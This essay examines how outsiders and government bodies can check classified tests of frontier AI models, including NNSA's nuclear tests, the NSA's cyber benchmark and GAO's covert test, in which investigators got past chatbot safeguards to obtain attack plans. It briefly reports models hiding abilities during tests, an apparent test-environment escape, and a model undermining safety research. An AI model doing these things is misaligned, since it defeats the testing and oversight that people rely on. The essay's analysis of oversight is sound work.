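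The conclusion also depends on the reader's estimate of the risk before the test. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous would still put the risk at 10% after a clean verdict from the best test. If their starting estimates differ, two reasonable people can read the same verdict, trust the testers equally and disagree about whether to release the model.

### How to read silence

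Often there is no verdict at all. Whether that should worry anyone depends on what the agency normally publishes.

Suppose the agency in the example uses its best test and never publishes bad verdicts. The test flags 180 models, of which 90 are dangerous and 90 are safe. If the agency publishes every clean verdict, only those 180 models go unreported, so an unreported model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If it publishes a random half of the clean verdicts, another 410 models go unreported. The unreported group then has 590 models, 95 of them dangerous, and the chance falls to about 16%. If it publishes nothing, the chance stays at the original 10%.

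Untested models have the same effect. If the agency tested a random half of the models and published every clean verdict, the figure for a model with no published verdict would again be about 16%. Readers who know the agency's publication policy therefore still can't work out what its silence implies unless they also know how many models it has tested.

Anthropic stated in two of its system cards that its policy was not to publish NNSA's results. If the company applied that policy to good and bad results alike, the lack of a nuclear verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 is no reason to think worse of the model. The same goes for CAISI's silence about any particular American model, since the unit has published no full report on one under the name CAISI.

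Publishing nothing helps an agency keep bad results secret. If it published a few clean verdicts, readers would have reason to suspect the models that didn't get one. The Energy Department's "no comment" rule avoids the same problem by requiring one answer to every question. But under such a policy, the public doesn't learn about the good results either.

A change in what a company publishes is harder to interpret. Anthropic's newer cards have no nuclear heading, which could follow from its narrower thresholds. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported another possible cause in March. President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. Unlike the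 Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label, this instruction went to agencies across the government. If it ended the nuclear tests, the heading is missing because of the dispute, and readers can't conclude anything from its absence about what the newer models can do.

### The one published set of figures

Anthropic did publish numbers for one part of the nuclear work. It reported that, in preliminary tests on synthetic prompts, its classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

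A reader can work out the share of harmful prompts from these three figures. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. The errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so the harmful prompts were 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%, of the total. If there were about 300 prompts, as FedScoop reported, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

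Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of benign conversations would flag none of 80 about one time in five. At 3.7%, it would still flag none about one time in twenty, so a test with no false alarms can't confidently exclude a true rate near 4%.

The published test is consistent with false alarm rates of both 0.1% and 4%, and the difference would matter a great deal in real use, where most conversations are harmless. In another invented example, 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful, and the classifier catches about 95 of them. At a false alarm rate of 4%, it would also flag almost 4,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 43 would be right. At 0.1%, about half would be right.

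The overall accuracy figure is even less useful on its own, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that labelled everything benign would catch nothing, yet it would be right about 27% of the time on the synthetic prompts and 99.9% of the time on the invented traffic.

The prompts also provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would, because many are variations on the same examples. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones the engineers had already used to make adjustments. Reusing those prompts would probably make the results look better than they should.

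Anthropic took the lack of false alarms in the test to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. In live use, it wrongly flagged some news conversations, so its false-alarm rate outside the test was not zero. This doesn't refute Anthropic's inference, because news is a different category.

Numbers can also be misunderstood. Axios first described the classifier's 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, then had to correct its story. They were harmful conversations labelled harmless, which is a much more serious kind of error. Someone could notice the mistake because the figures were public.

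All of these figures measure only the filter, so they would be the same whether Claude could answer a dangerous question perfectly or not at all. The public has no comparable figure for Claude's nuclear ability.

### A model that never saw the secrets

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the exercise shows much. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

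A bakery's chatbot that has never read the secret glaze recipe can't repeat it. The head baker could question it for a year without getting the recipe, and the failure wouldn't show whether the baker was good at questioning chatbots.

In the earlier example, Khlaaf would start from a much lower chance of danger. If that chance were 1%, a clean verdict would reduce it to about 0.1% with the best test and about 0.9% with the worst. The model is probably safe in both cases, but the test contributed little to that conclusion. No number of clean verdicts on models without dangerous knowledge can show which of the two tests the agency has. To find out, testers would need to try the test on a model they know to be dangerous, which they could make inside a secure facility by training a model on secret material. Outsiders don't know whether any model has ever failed NNSA's tests.

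Anthropic and NNSA had both given reasons for the tests that partly answer her. Anthropic wrote that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. By that reasoning, the classifier is worth having even if today's model contains little dangerous information. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that there was a "national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks, and described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated" for the job. Neither argument shows that the Claude models NNSA tested contained any dangerous information.

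A stronger reply is that a model can help a weapons programme without knowing any secrets. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes testers who got useful information from the model about equipment, facilities to rent and companies that could help with building a weapon, including some that were more likely than others to violate US export restrictions. None of that requires classified training data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) raises the possibility that language models will soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. In its worst case, the best systems rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. The Princeton student who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 used only public sources.

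The same works also limit this reply. OpenAI described information as only one ingredient of a successful weapons programme. According to the 2025 paper, past efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because fissile material was hard to get and the large facilities involved were visible. A chatbot might still help someone conceal a purchase.

Khlaaf's objection is therefore a strong argument against treating a clean result as proof that the test or the filter works. It is a much weaker argument against testing itself, and the objection weakens as models get better at working things out from public knowledge. How far it applies to NNSA's work depends on whether the testers were looking for leaked secrets or for any kind of useful help, which the public doesn't know.

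### What a verdict can still support

NNSA's testers know the right answers and outsiders don't, so an unfavorable verdict from them deserves a lot of weight. An example would be a report that a model accurately described a secret component. If they raise a false alarm, the cause is more likely to be an overcautious standard than a mistake about physics.

A verdict that a model lacks a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a verdict that it has one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that observing a model's answers can establish that it has an ability but is a poor basis for claiming that something is absent. A model that hides a property during a test produces the same record as one that never had it. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1,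 which is some reassurance about that model, but a reader of a classified verdict wouldn't know whether the testers had checked for it.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the claim is broader than the evidence supports. Every classified verdict is fragile in the first sense for the public, who can't repeat the test. Seth and Sankarapu stress that a fragile claim may still be true, and that tests of behaviour are often adequate for narrow claims. An example of a narrow claim is "Our testers did not get a working design out of this version", as opposed to "This model poses no nuclear risk".

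A weapons designer may recognise a good answer from a language model without knowing which prompts or tools would produce one. A reader can therefore trust NNSA to mark the answers correctly and still doubt that its staff saw the best answers the model could give.

A developer's incentives affect how much weight a verdict deserves. Developers want government contracts, which gives them good reason to publicise a clean verdict and keep quiet about a bad one. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Salem. McCaslin and colleagues cite precedents from other industries, including Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about the drug Vioxx for five years. Nobody has shown that an AI company did anything similar with a classified test.

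An agency that clears a dangerous model will take the blame if something goes wrong, which encourages caution. But its government may want to use the model itself, or want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, which encourages approval. Seth and Sankarapu argue that pressure to release quickly, competition between states and the convenience of simple tests all favour shallow checks, even when nobody acts in bad faith.

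A verdict is more convincing when it goes against the interests of whoever issues it. After the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, a clean verdict on Claude from one of them would have been politically awkward and therefore fairly credible, while a bad verdict would have needed more evidence behind it. The reverse would apply to a company in favour with the government.

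Comparisons between models are easier to trust than absolute verdicts. If the same testers put the same questions to two models with equal effort, an overly lenient threshold or a poor choice of questions affects both results. A finding that a model is "no more helpful than the previous model" can therefore be informative even when a finding of "no significant concern" is not. But it reassures only readers who have some reason to think the previous model was safe.

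## Who inside government can check a verdict

Readers who can't see the evidence behind a verdict could still rely on it if someone independent had seen that evidence and agreed. A reviewer inside the US government would need permission to see the results, enough skill to recognise a bad test, and some independence from the people who ran it. To help the public, the reviewer would also have to be free to publish their conclusions.

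| Possible checker | Access to classified results | Ability to repeat a test | Freedom to publish | Closest known example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another testing agency | Needs clearances and a need to know | Good for cyber, poor for nuclear weapons | Only if the agency that classified the result agrees | The NSA's 2024 review of language models |
| Second weapons laboratory | Good, if NNSA shares the results | Very good for nuclear weapons | Only through NNSA | Laboratories' reviews of each other's weapons work |
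| Inspector general | Broad within one department, with national security exceptions | Limited without outside experts | Unclassified findings | Simulated attack on a Commerce Department bureau |
| Government Accountability Office | Broad, but weaker for intelligence activities | Limited without outside experts | Unclassified findings | Audit of covert tests at airports |
| Congressional committee | Members through their office, staff with clearances | None of its own | Very limited for secret details | Hearings and briefings |

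None of the examples in the last column was a check on a classified verdict about an AI model. Such a check could have happened without the public knowing, because the report would probably be classified too.

### Other testers

Several agencies have the skills to check a cyber test. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury and CISA build the benchmarking process alongside the NSA, so CISA's staff should know how the test works. CAISI's staff have tested the hacking abilities of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3. NSA (2026) lists CAISI's successor as a partner in October guidance on handling AI incidents, so the NSA and the successor already work together. That makes a second test easier to arrange, but close partners may be reluctant to contradict each other.

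The NSA has also judged models that other parts of government wanted to use. In November 2024 it conducted a classified review of language models and found security concerns about Grok that it did not find with Claude, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The public knows about the review only because people familiar with it spoke to reporters. They said it made some parts of the Pentagon reluctant to use Grok. A Pentagon spokesman nevertheless said that the department looked forward to adding Grok to its official AI platform. The public can't tell whether officials fixed the problem, found that it was exaggerated, or decided to accept it.

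For tests of what AI models know about nuclear weapons, the best-qualified checker is a second weapons laboratory. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore both design nuclear weapons and have long reviewed each other's work. Either could write its own questions, put them to the same version of a model, and mark the answers with full knowledge of the classified information. But both work for NNSA, which would decide whether to ask for a second opinion and whether to release it. The nuclear passage in Anthropic's cards doesn't mention a second opinion.

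The value of a second laboratory depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 were dangerous. If a test catches half of those and wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones, a model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. If a second laboratory runs an equally good test whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, 25 dangerous models and 729 safe ones pass both, and the chance falls to 3.3%. If the second laboratory reuses the first one's questions and marking scheme, and so makes the same errors, the chance stays at 5.8%.

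### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's Director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. It argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors, and it proposes using independent assessors with security clearances.

The order's text in the Federal Register leaves "such a determination" to the Director, but it is unclear which determination that means. The Federation and the law firm Wilson Sonsini think it includes deciding whether a particular model qualifies. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter to two White House officials, took it to mean deciding when to share assessments. On Budd's reading, several agencies set the standard together, which weakens the Federation's objection. But the Director would then control who outside government sees the results, which makes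 them harder to check.

The Director must consult other officials, including the head of CISA, which has its own technical staff. This partly answers the Federation, because the head of CISA could object to a lenient threshold before the Director decided. But the Director doesn't need anyone's agreement, and the order doesn't require the Director to show these officials the scores, answer their objections in writing or wait for a second test. They all serve under the president, so political pressure for a particular answer could affect all of them.

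The order gives a developer no right to see its assessment or appeal it. It is common for one person to set a standard and apply it, as university lecturers do when they write and mark exams, but students can see their marked papers and appeal.

If self-interest distorts the NSA's decisions, it may lead the agency to include too many AI models. DiMolfetta reported that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models, and a low threshold would bring in more of them. Including too many would be fairly harmless, but it would not show whether the agency tested them well.

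### Inspectors general

Most large departments have an inspector general, an official who audits the department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The Energy Department's inspector general covers NNSA, and the NSA has its own. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to the records of the bodies they audit, including classified records. The head of a department normally can't stop an audit. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, where the Secretary can halt some audits on national security grounds but must inform Congress.

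Some inspectors general run technical tests themselves. FEDweek's *Another Simulated Attack Finds Weakness in Agency Cyber Defenses* describes a simulated attack by the Commerce Department's inspector general on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls. The auditors reported that the bureau did not effectively detect or respond to the attack. They did not name the systems they had tested, so the public learned the result without learning where the bureau was vulnerable.

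An inspector general could audit a classified AI test without knowing how to design a bomb. They could check whether the testers set the threshold before seeing the results, whether the tested version was the one that went on sale, and whether the wording of the verdict matched the scores. They could answer these questions from records, and the answers would reveal little about weapons. To judge whether the test questions were any good, they would need help from scientists who had not written them.

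Inspectors general are less independent than this access suggests, because the president can remove them after notifying Congress. Each also audits only one department, while a single model may be tested by NNSA for nuclear risks, the NSA for cyber risks and CAISI for biological risks.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, so it is independent of the officials whose work it reviews. Some of its staff have security clearances. It can demand agency records and sue if an agency refuses, but it can't sue for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

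This exception could matter for the NSA's benchmark. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision, and Wilson Sonsini expects the process to operate as "a classified intelligence function". If the president legally designated the process as an intelligence function, GAO would need the NSA's cooperation to see its records. GAO would have a stronger legal claim to similar records at the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits.

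GAO has audited secret tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration secretly tries to get past its own airport screeners to find weaknesses. GAO examined these tests and issued an unclassified version of its report, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. GAO found that a process created in 2015 to deal with the weaknesses had not yet resolved any of them. The unclassified version disclosed this without revealing how to get a weapon onto an aircraft. An auditor could similarly ask NNSA how many of the weaknesses its testers found in Claude have been fixed by Anthropic, and whether the testers tried again afterwards.

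Auditors can also judge whether tests are thorough enough. In 2018 GAO reviewed the Pentagon's cybersecurity tests of weapon systems. It found that the Pentagon had not tested every programme and that the tests did not reflect the full range of threats, HSToday reported. The Intercept (2018) reported from the same review that one programme took months to install security fixes that were due within three weeks.

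Two more recent GAO reviews concerned problems similar to those in NNSA's and the NSA's tests of commercial models, though neither audited those tests. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes one of them, an October report on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. The other examined whether a reorganisation of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office affected its ability to oversee classified programmes.

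GAO has limited staff and mostly works on what Congress requests. In March 2026, Republican congressman Pfluger asked it to examine how terrorists use AI and how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to stop them (Pfluger 2026). GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that the work would have to wait until staff were free from other projects. The question about companies doesn't mention classified tests, but it might lead auditors to them.

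### GAO's test of four chatbots

In November 2026 GAO released the results of its own test of commercial AI, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to review the malicious use of AI. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They used usage statistics to identify the four most popular AI platforms as of April (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini), then randomly assigned each to a scenario and gave it a letter from A to D. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the companies did not know about the tests.

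GAO ran the experiment once with each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four took less than 12 hours to produce information that could help someone carry out an attack, including methods and specific targets. Three also suggested a time, though one named only a season. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques.

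GAO worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans it could safely check, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. On site visits, investigators noticed that one plan had put roads in the wrong places and another had overlooked high walls around its targets, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", but warned that the platforms could combine it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

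A single experiment could involve many prompts. GAO discussed more than 300 of them with one of the companies, whose representatives classed a third of the answers as harmless and another third as refusals. They said that in others the model had steered the user towards something less harmful. According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but said the safeguards had not worked in this case because the investigators still got the information they wanted. Walsh was counting completed plans, which is a better measure of the danger than the company's count of individual answers because an attacker can ignore the refusals and keep trying.

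GAO withheld the prompts, the dangerous details and which of the four names each letter label stood for, so a reader can't tell which company's product did what. It published its scenarios, how it chose the platforms, a table of results and letters from the companies.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. In the excerpts Mascaro quotes, Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, OpenAI said work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. But according to FedScoop, it also said it could not verify GAO's findings and disputed the comparison between models. ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but without the exact prompts, the companies may not be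 able to repeat the tests. Anthropic had much the same difficulty checking GAO's result as the public has checking NNSA's.

Anthropic had reason to dispute the comparison. Each platform faced only one scenario in one experiment, so the test can't rank the four platforms or establish how often an attempt on each would succeed. An attempt that works only 5% of the time could still have worked in that one experiment. If all four platforms shared the same success rate, four successes out of four would be reasonable evidence that the rate was above about 47%, but they probably don't share one.

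Despite these limits, the test shows that auditors can find important weaknesses in AI safeguards without access to secrets. The investigators needed no agreement with the companies and used products that anyone can buy. One success on a platform was enough to prove that its safeguards could fail. Bomb specialists needed no classified answer key to judge whether a device would work.

GAO tested commercial products, not an agency's findings about them, so its test did not check a classified verdict. It used the models with their safeguards on, whereas CAISI often receives versions with safeguards reduced or removed. GAO also did not test for nuclear weapons knowledge or for the hacking abilities covered by the NSA's benchmark. If NNSA announced that none of the four models raised a significant nuclear concern, GAO's results would neither support nor contradict that verdict.

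A similar test could sometimes refute a verdict. If the NSA announced that no one could use a model to break into a certain kind of system, and an auditor then used the model to break into one, the verdict would be wrong. This works for hacking because the auditor can see whether the break-in succeeded. For nuclear weapons, an uncleared auditor could collect suspicious answers but would need someone with a clearance to assess them. An auditor's failed attempts would do little to confirm a clean verdict, because the agency might have more skilled testers.

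### Congress

Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but their staff need clearances. In practice, access also depends on which committee a member sits on. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, the armed services committees oversee NNSA's weapons work, and other committees oversee CISA and NIST. Members who want a full picture of one model may therefore have to combine information from briefings given to several committees. They also depend on staff who understand both AI and the classified subject matter, and few people do.

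Committees can question the testers in closed session, ask GAO to investigate and, usually through the majority party, issue subpoenas. They can't repeat a test themselves because they don't have laboratories. Demonstrations are less useful for checking a verdict. The House Homeland Security Committee's website describes one where lawmakers saw how attackers could get information about terrorism from AI tools. That may persuade members that the danger is real, but they can't judge from it whether an agency's test of a particular model was sound.

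The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official debate, but the House or Senate can punish its own members for revealing secrets. The intelligence committees can start a formal process to release classified information, but it is slow and rarely used. Sometimes a member instead tells the public something alarming without enough detail for anyone to assess it, as Senator Warner did with his remark about an AI tool breaking into classified systems.

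Two members of Congress wrote publicly to the administration about CAISI in the summer of 2026. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the senator's letter of 30 June to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd, a Republican, asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He set no deadline and did not ask to see any test results.

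Budd got part of what he wanted when CAISI's two July reports on Chinese models came out, although his letter may have had no influence on their release.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, made more specific demands. On 13 August he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and asked for answers by 1 September. The letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), contains four questions:

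- Why had the administration removed CAISI's two directors, taken down documents about its agreements with companies and blocked its reports?
- How did the department respond to Kimi K3's security problems, including an apparent escape from a test environment, and how would it prevent similar incidents?
- How would it measure and reduce the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
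- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

Khanna was particularly concerned that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing propaganda results in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, and a full answer to his first question might have explained why. But he didn't ask for the results of any classified test either, and as a member of the minority he could not issue a subpoena on his own. The vacancy he complained about lasted well past his deadline, and the head of NIST was still acting as director in November.

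Congress could replace such requests with a legal duty to report. In November 2025 the House passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which Capitol Releases identifies as Pfluger's bill. Each year, the Department of Homeland Security would have to assess the threat from terrorist groups that use AI. The Senate had not voted on the bill when MeriTalk wrote about Pfluger's request to GAO. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, the department could comply fully without mentioning NNSA's or the NSA's tests, because the bill concerns what terrorists do with AI.

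The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines frameworks for transparency and security testing. The service's brief descriptions of these proposals don't mention a duty to send classified results to Congress. A narrower law could require each testing agency to tell the relevant committees which models it had tested, what it had concluded and whether anyone had repeated the tests. The details could go in a classified annex.

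Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Hassan is expected to chair the Senate's homeland security committee. She has said one of her first hearings will be about the risks of AI. She could discuss the public result of GAO's test with the companies, and ask officials in a closed session how it compares with what the government's own testers found.

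## What people outside government can establish

Journalists, researchers and customers can't question the testers in a closed session, as members of Congress can, and no law entitles them to see a classified score. But they can ask the government for documents about its testing, as a nonprofit group did in August 2026.

### The right to ask for records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. The Act doesn't apply to companies, so someone who wanted the "high-level metrics" that NNSA sends to Anthropic would have to ask NNSA for its copy.

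Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under the president's order on secrecy. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute tells agencies to withhold. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose and puts an asterisk beside any that one court accepted and another rejected. The Atomic Energy Act is a well-established example, so a request for NNSA's nuclear scores would almost certainly fail. Exemption 5 covers internal documents that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as the advice officials exchange before a decision. It is meant to let officials speak frankly while they are still deciding.

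If someone requested the list of risk indicators that NNSA gave Anthropic, NNSA could withhold it only under one of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. The label "controlled unclassified information" is not itself an exemption, but NNSA could probably find one that applies, because the nuclear variant of the label has its own statute.

An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would reveal a secret. Lawyers call this a "Glomar" response, after a ship the CIA used to raise part of a Soviet submarine. The reasoning is the same as for the Energy Department's "no comment" rule.

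### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. The request, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), lists six kinds of records. Three concern the text of the voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release, the companies that officials had invited or considered, and the framework's legal basis. The other three concern GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July to collect reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

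The group did not send the request to the NSA or NNSA, and it did not ask for test results. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the classified benchmarks and thresholds "are not the subject of these requests". Even if the group won completely, the public would learn how the reviews work but not their results.

The National Cyber Director's office told Protect Democracy on 17 August that it would need more than the usual 20 days to answer the group's request because it had few people to search for the records. The Treasury and the Commerce Department missed a ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request. The science office asked the group to send its request again by another route. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal court in Washington and asked the court to order them to release the records by the end of the month.

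Its main argument for moving quickly was that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. On the ordinary timetable for such lawsuits, several models could go through the review before the public learned the rules. The legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were also due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to renew them.

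The science office released 132 pages by mid-September. According to Marcus, the pages showed that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Officials had blacked out nearly everything else.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms that companies accepted when they joined GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying "trusted partners" with early access to models, and the legal basis for both programmes. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

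The government refused in a letter on 30 October that covered all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It attached a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the index.

| Record | Length | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
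| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 4, which the government cited for the messages, covers confidential commercial information. Officials said they had derived the lists of trusted partners from customer lists submitted in confidence.

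### How strong the grounds are

The government's best case is for withholding the draft executive order, which contains a discussion with government lawyers about legal authority. Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and legal discussions of this kind.

The government's case for withholding the framework is weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to classified information, and in early August a White House official told Axios that the framework was unclassified but that officials would not "broadcast" it to everyone. The final text may include the classified thresholds, or officials may have classified the framework later. The president's order allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. If the thresholds are the only secret part, the government could black them out and release the rest, but it told Protect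 Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages.

Exemption 5 also fits a finished policy less well than a draft, because the advice stage is over. The government also cited the presidential communications privilege, which can still apply after a decision is made. But in 2013 a judge in the same court rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government.

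The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law keeps secret the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. Neither a framework written by officials nor a list of customers seems to fit these terms, though a court might read them broadly.

The first message about trusted partners in the index is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could have early access before they had finished writing the rules. The timing fits the complaint's account that in late June the government let a limited group of trusted partners use Claude Mythos 5 again before it lifted the restrictions altogether.

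Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. If the case continues, the judge can read the disputed pages in private without a security clearance. Judges usually defer to agencies about what would harm national security, but they are more willing to question whether an agency has followed the rules for classifying a document.

People outside government might have a better chance of success if they asked NNSA, the NSA or CAISI's successor for less sensitive facts, such as how many models were tested, when, and which versions. Protect Democracy's request didn't ask for these.

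### Testing the models without the secrets

Outsiders can also test the models using unclassified proxies, which are tests that are built from public information and stand in for classified ones. A nuclear proxy might test whether a model can solve reactor physics problems, run simulation software used in civil engineering, or recognise which industrial goods are subject to export controls. A weapons programme needs all of these skills, and none of the answers is secret.

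In the bakery example, an outsider who doesn't know the glaze recipe could ask the chatbot how to make caramel. If it can't explain how to keep sugar from crystallising, it is unlikely to work out the glaze. But even perfect instructions for caramel wouldn't show that it could work out how the glaze differs.

A low score on a nuclear proxy is therefore more informative than a high one. Suppose again that a perfect classified test would show that 100 of 1,000 models would give dangerous help. Of these 100, 90 score well on the proxy, but so do 400 of the 900 safe models, because many of them are good at physics.

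| Proxy score | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this score is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 400 | 18% |
| Low | 10 | 500 | 2% |

Before the test, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. A low score lowers that chance to 2%, while a high score raises it to less than 20%. As models improve, nearly all of them will score high, and a high score will be even weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

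The figures in the table are invented. Filling it in for real models would require knowing which ones are dangerous, which is what the classified test is meant to determine. An outsider can measure how well a model does on the proxy but not how well the proxy predicts the classified result.

A more realistic nuclear proxy would help only up to a point, because the more closely it resembles the classified test, the more likely it is to become classified too, as the Princeton student's bomb design did.

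A low score can also be wrong because the testers used poor prompts or the model refused. Outsiders can remove a model's safeguards themselves only if the model is open-weight, and the strongest American models are not.

Cyber proxies are better because anyone can see whether an attack has worked, and one success is enough to show that a model can do it, as in GAO's test of chatbots. But success against a fully updated web browser does not show whether the model could also break into a power station's control system or a military network, which outsiders cannot legally attack.

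Proxies may be most useful for showing that a verdict is out of date. If a developer's new model does far better than the last one on public physics and hacking tests, an old verdict of "no significant concern" has lost some of its value, even if it was right at the time. A reader can then ask whether anyone has repeated the classified test, even without knowing how it works.

### Results that outsiders can't repeat

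Outsiders have trouble checking many unclassified results too. In June 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results.

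Simula assessed the documentation and did not run the tests itself. Both models were offline at the time because of the government's export order, but Simula's reasons would have applied even if they had been available. Some results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, some on very large computing budgets, and some on settings that customers can't select.

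Simula reported that a safeguard running in the background makes the model do worse at advanced tasks, and that Anthropic doesn't explicitly tell users when this happens. An outsider testing the public version could therefore mistake a low score caused by the safeguard for a lack of ability.

Simula's researchers also thought Anthropic had placed an unfavourable UK AISI finding quietly beneath a reassuring headline in the card. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula could make this criticism only because the card included the finding. If the same result had come from a classified test and reached the public as one sentence, readers could not have compared the headline with the evidence.

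Simula found similar limits in the cards from OpenAI and Google. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

### Reviewers who see more than the public

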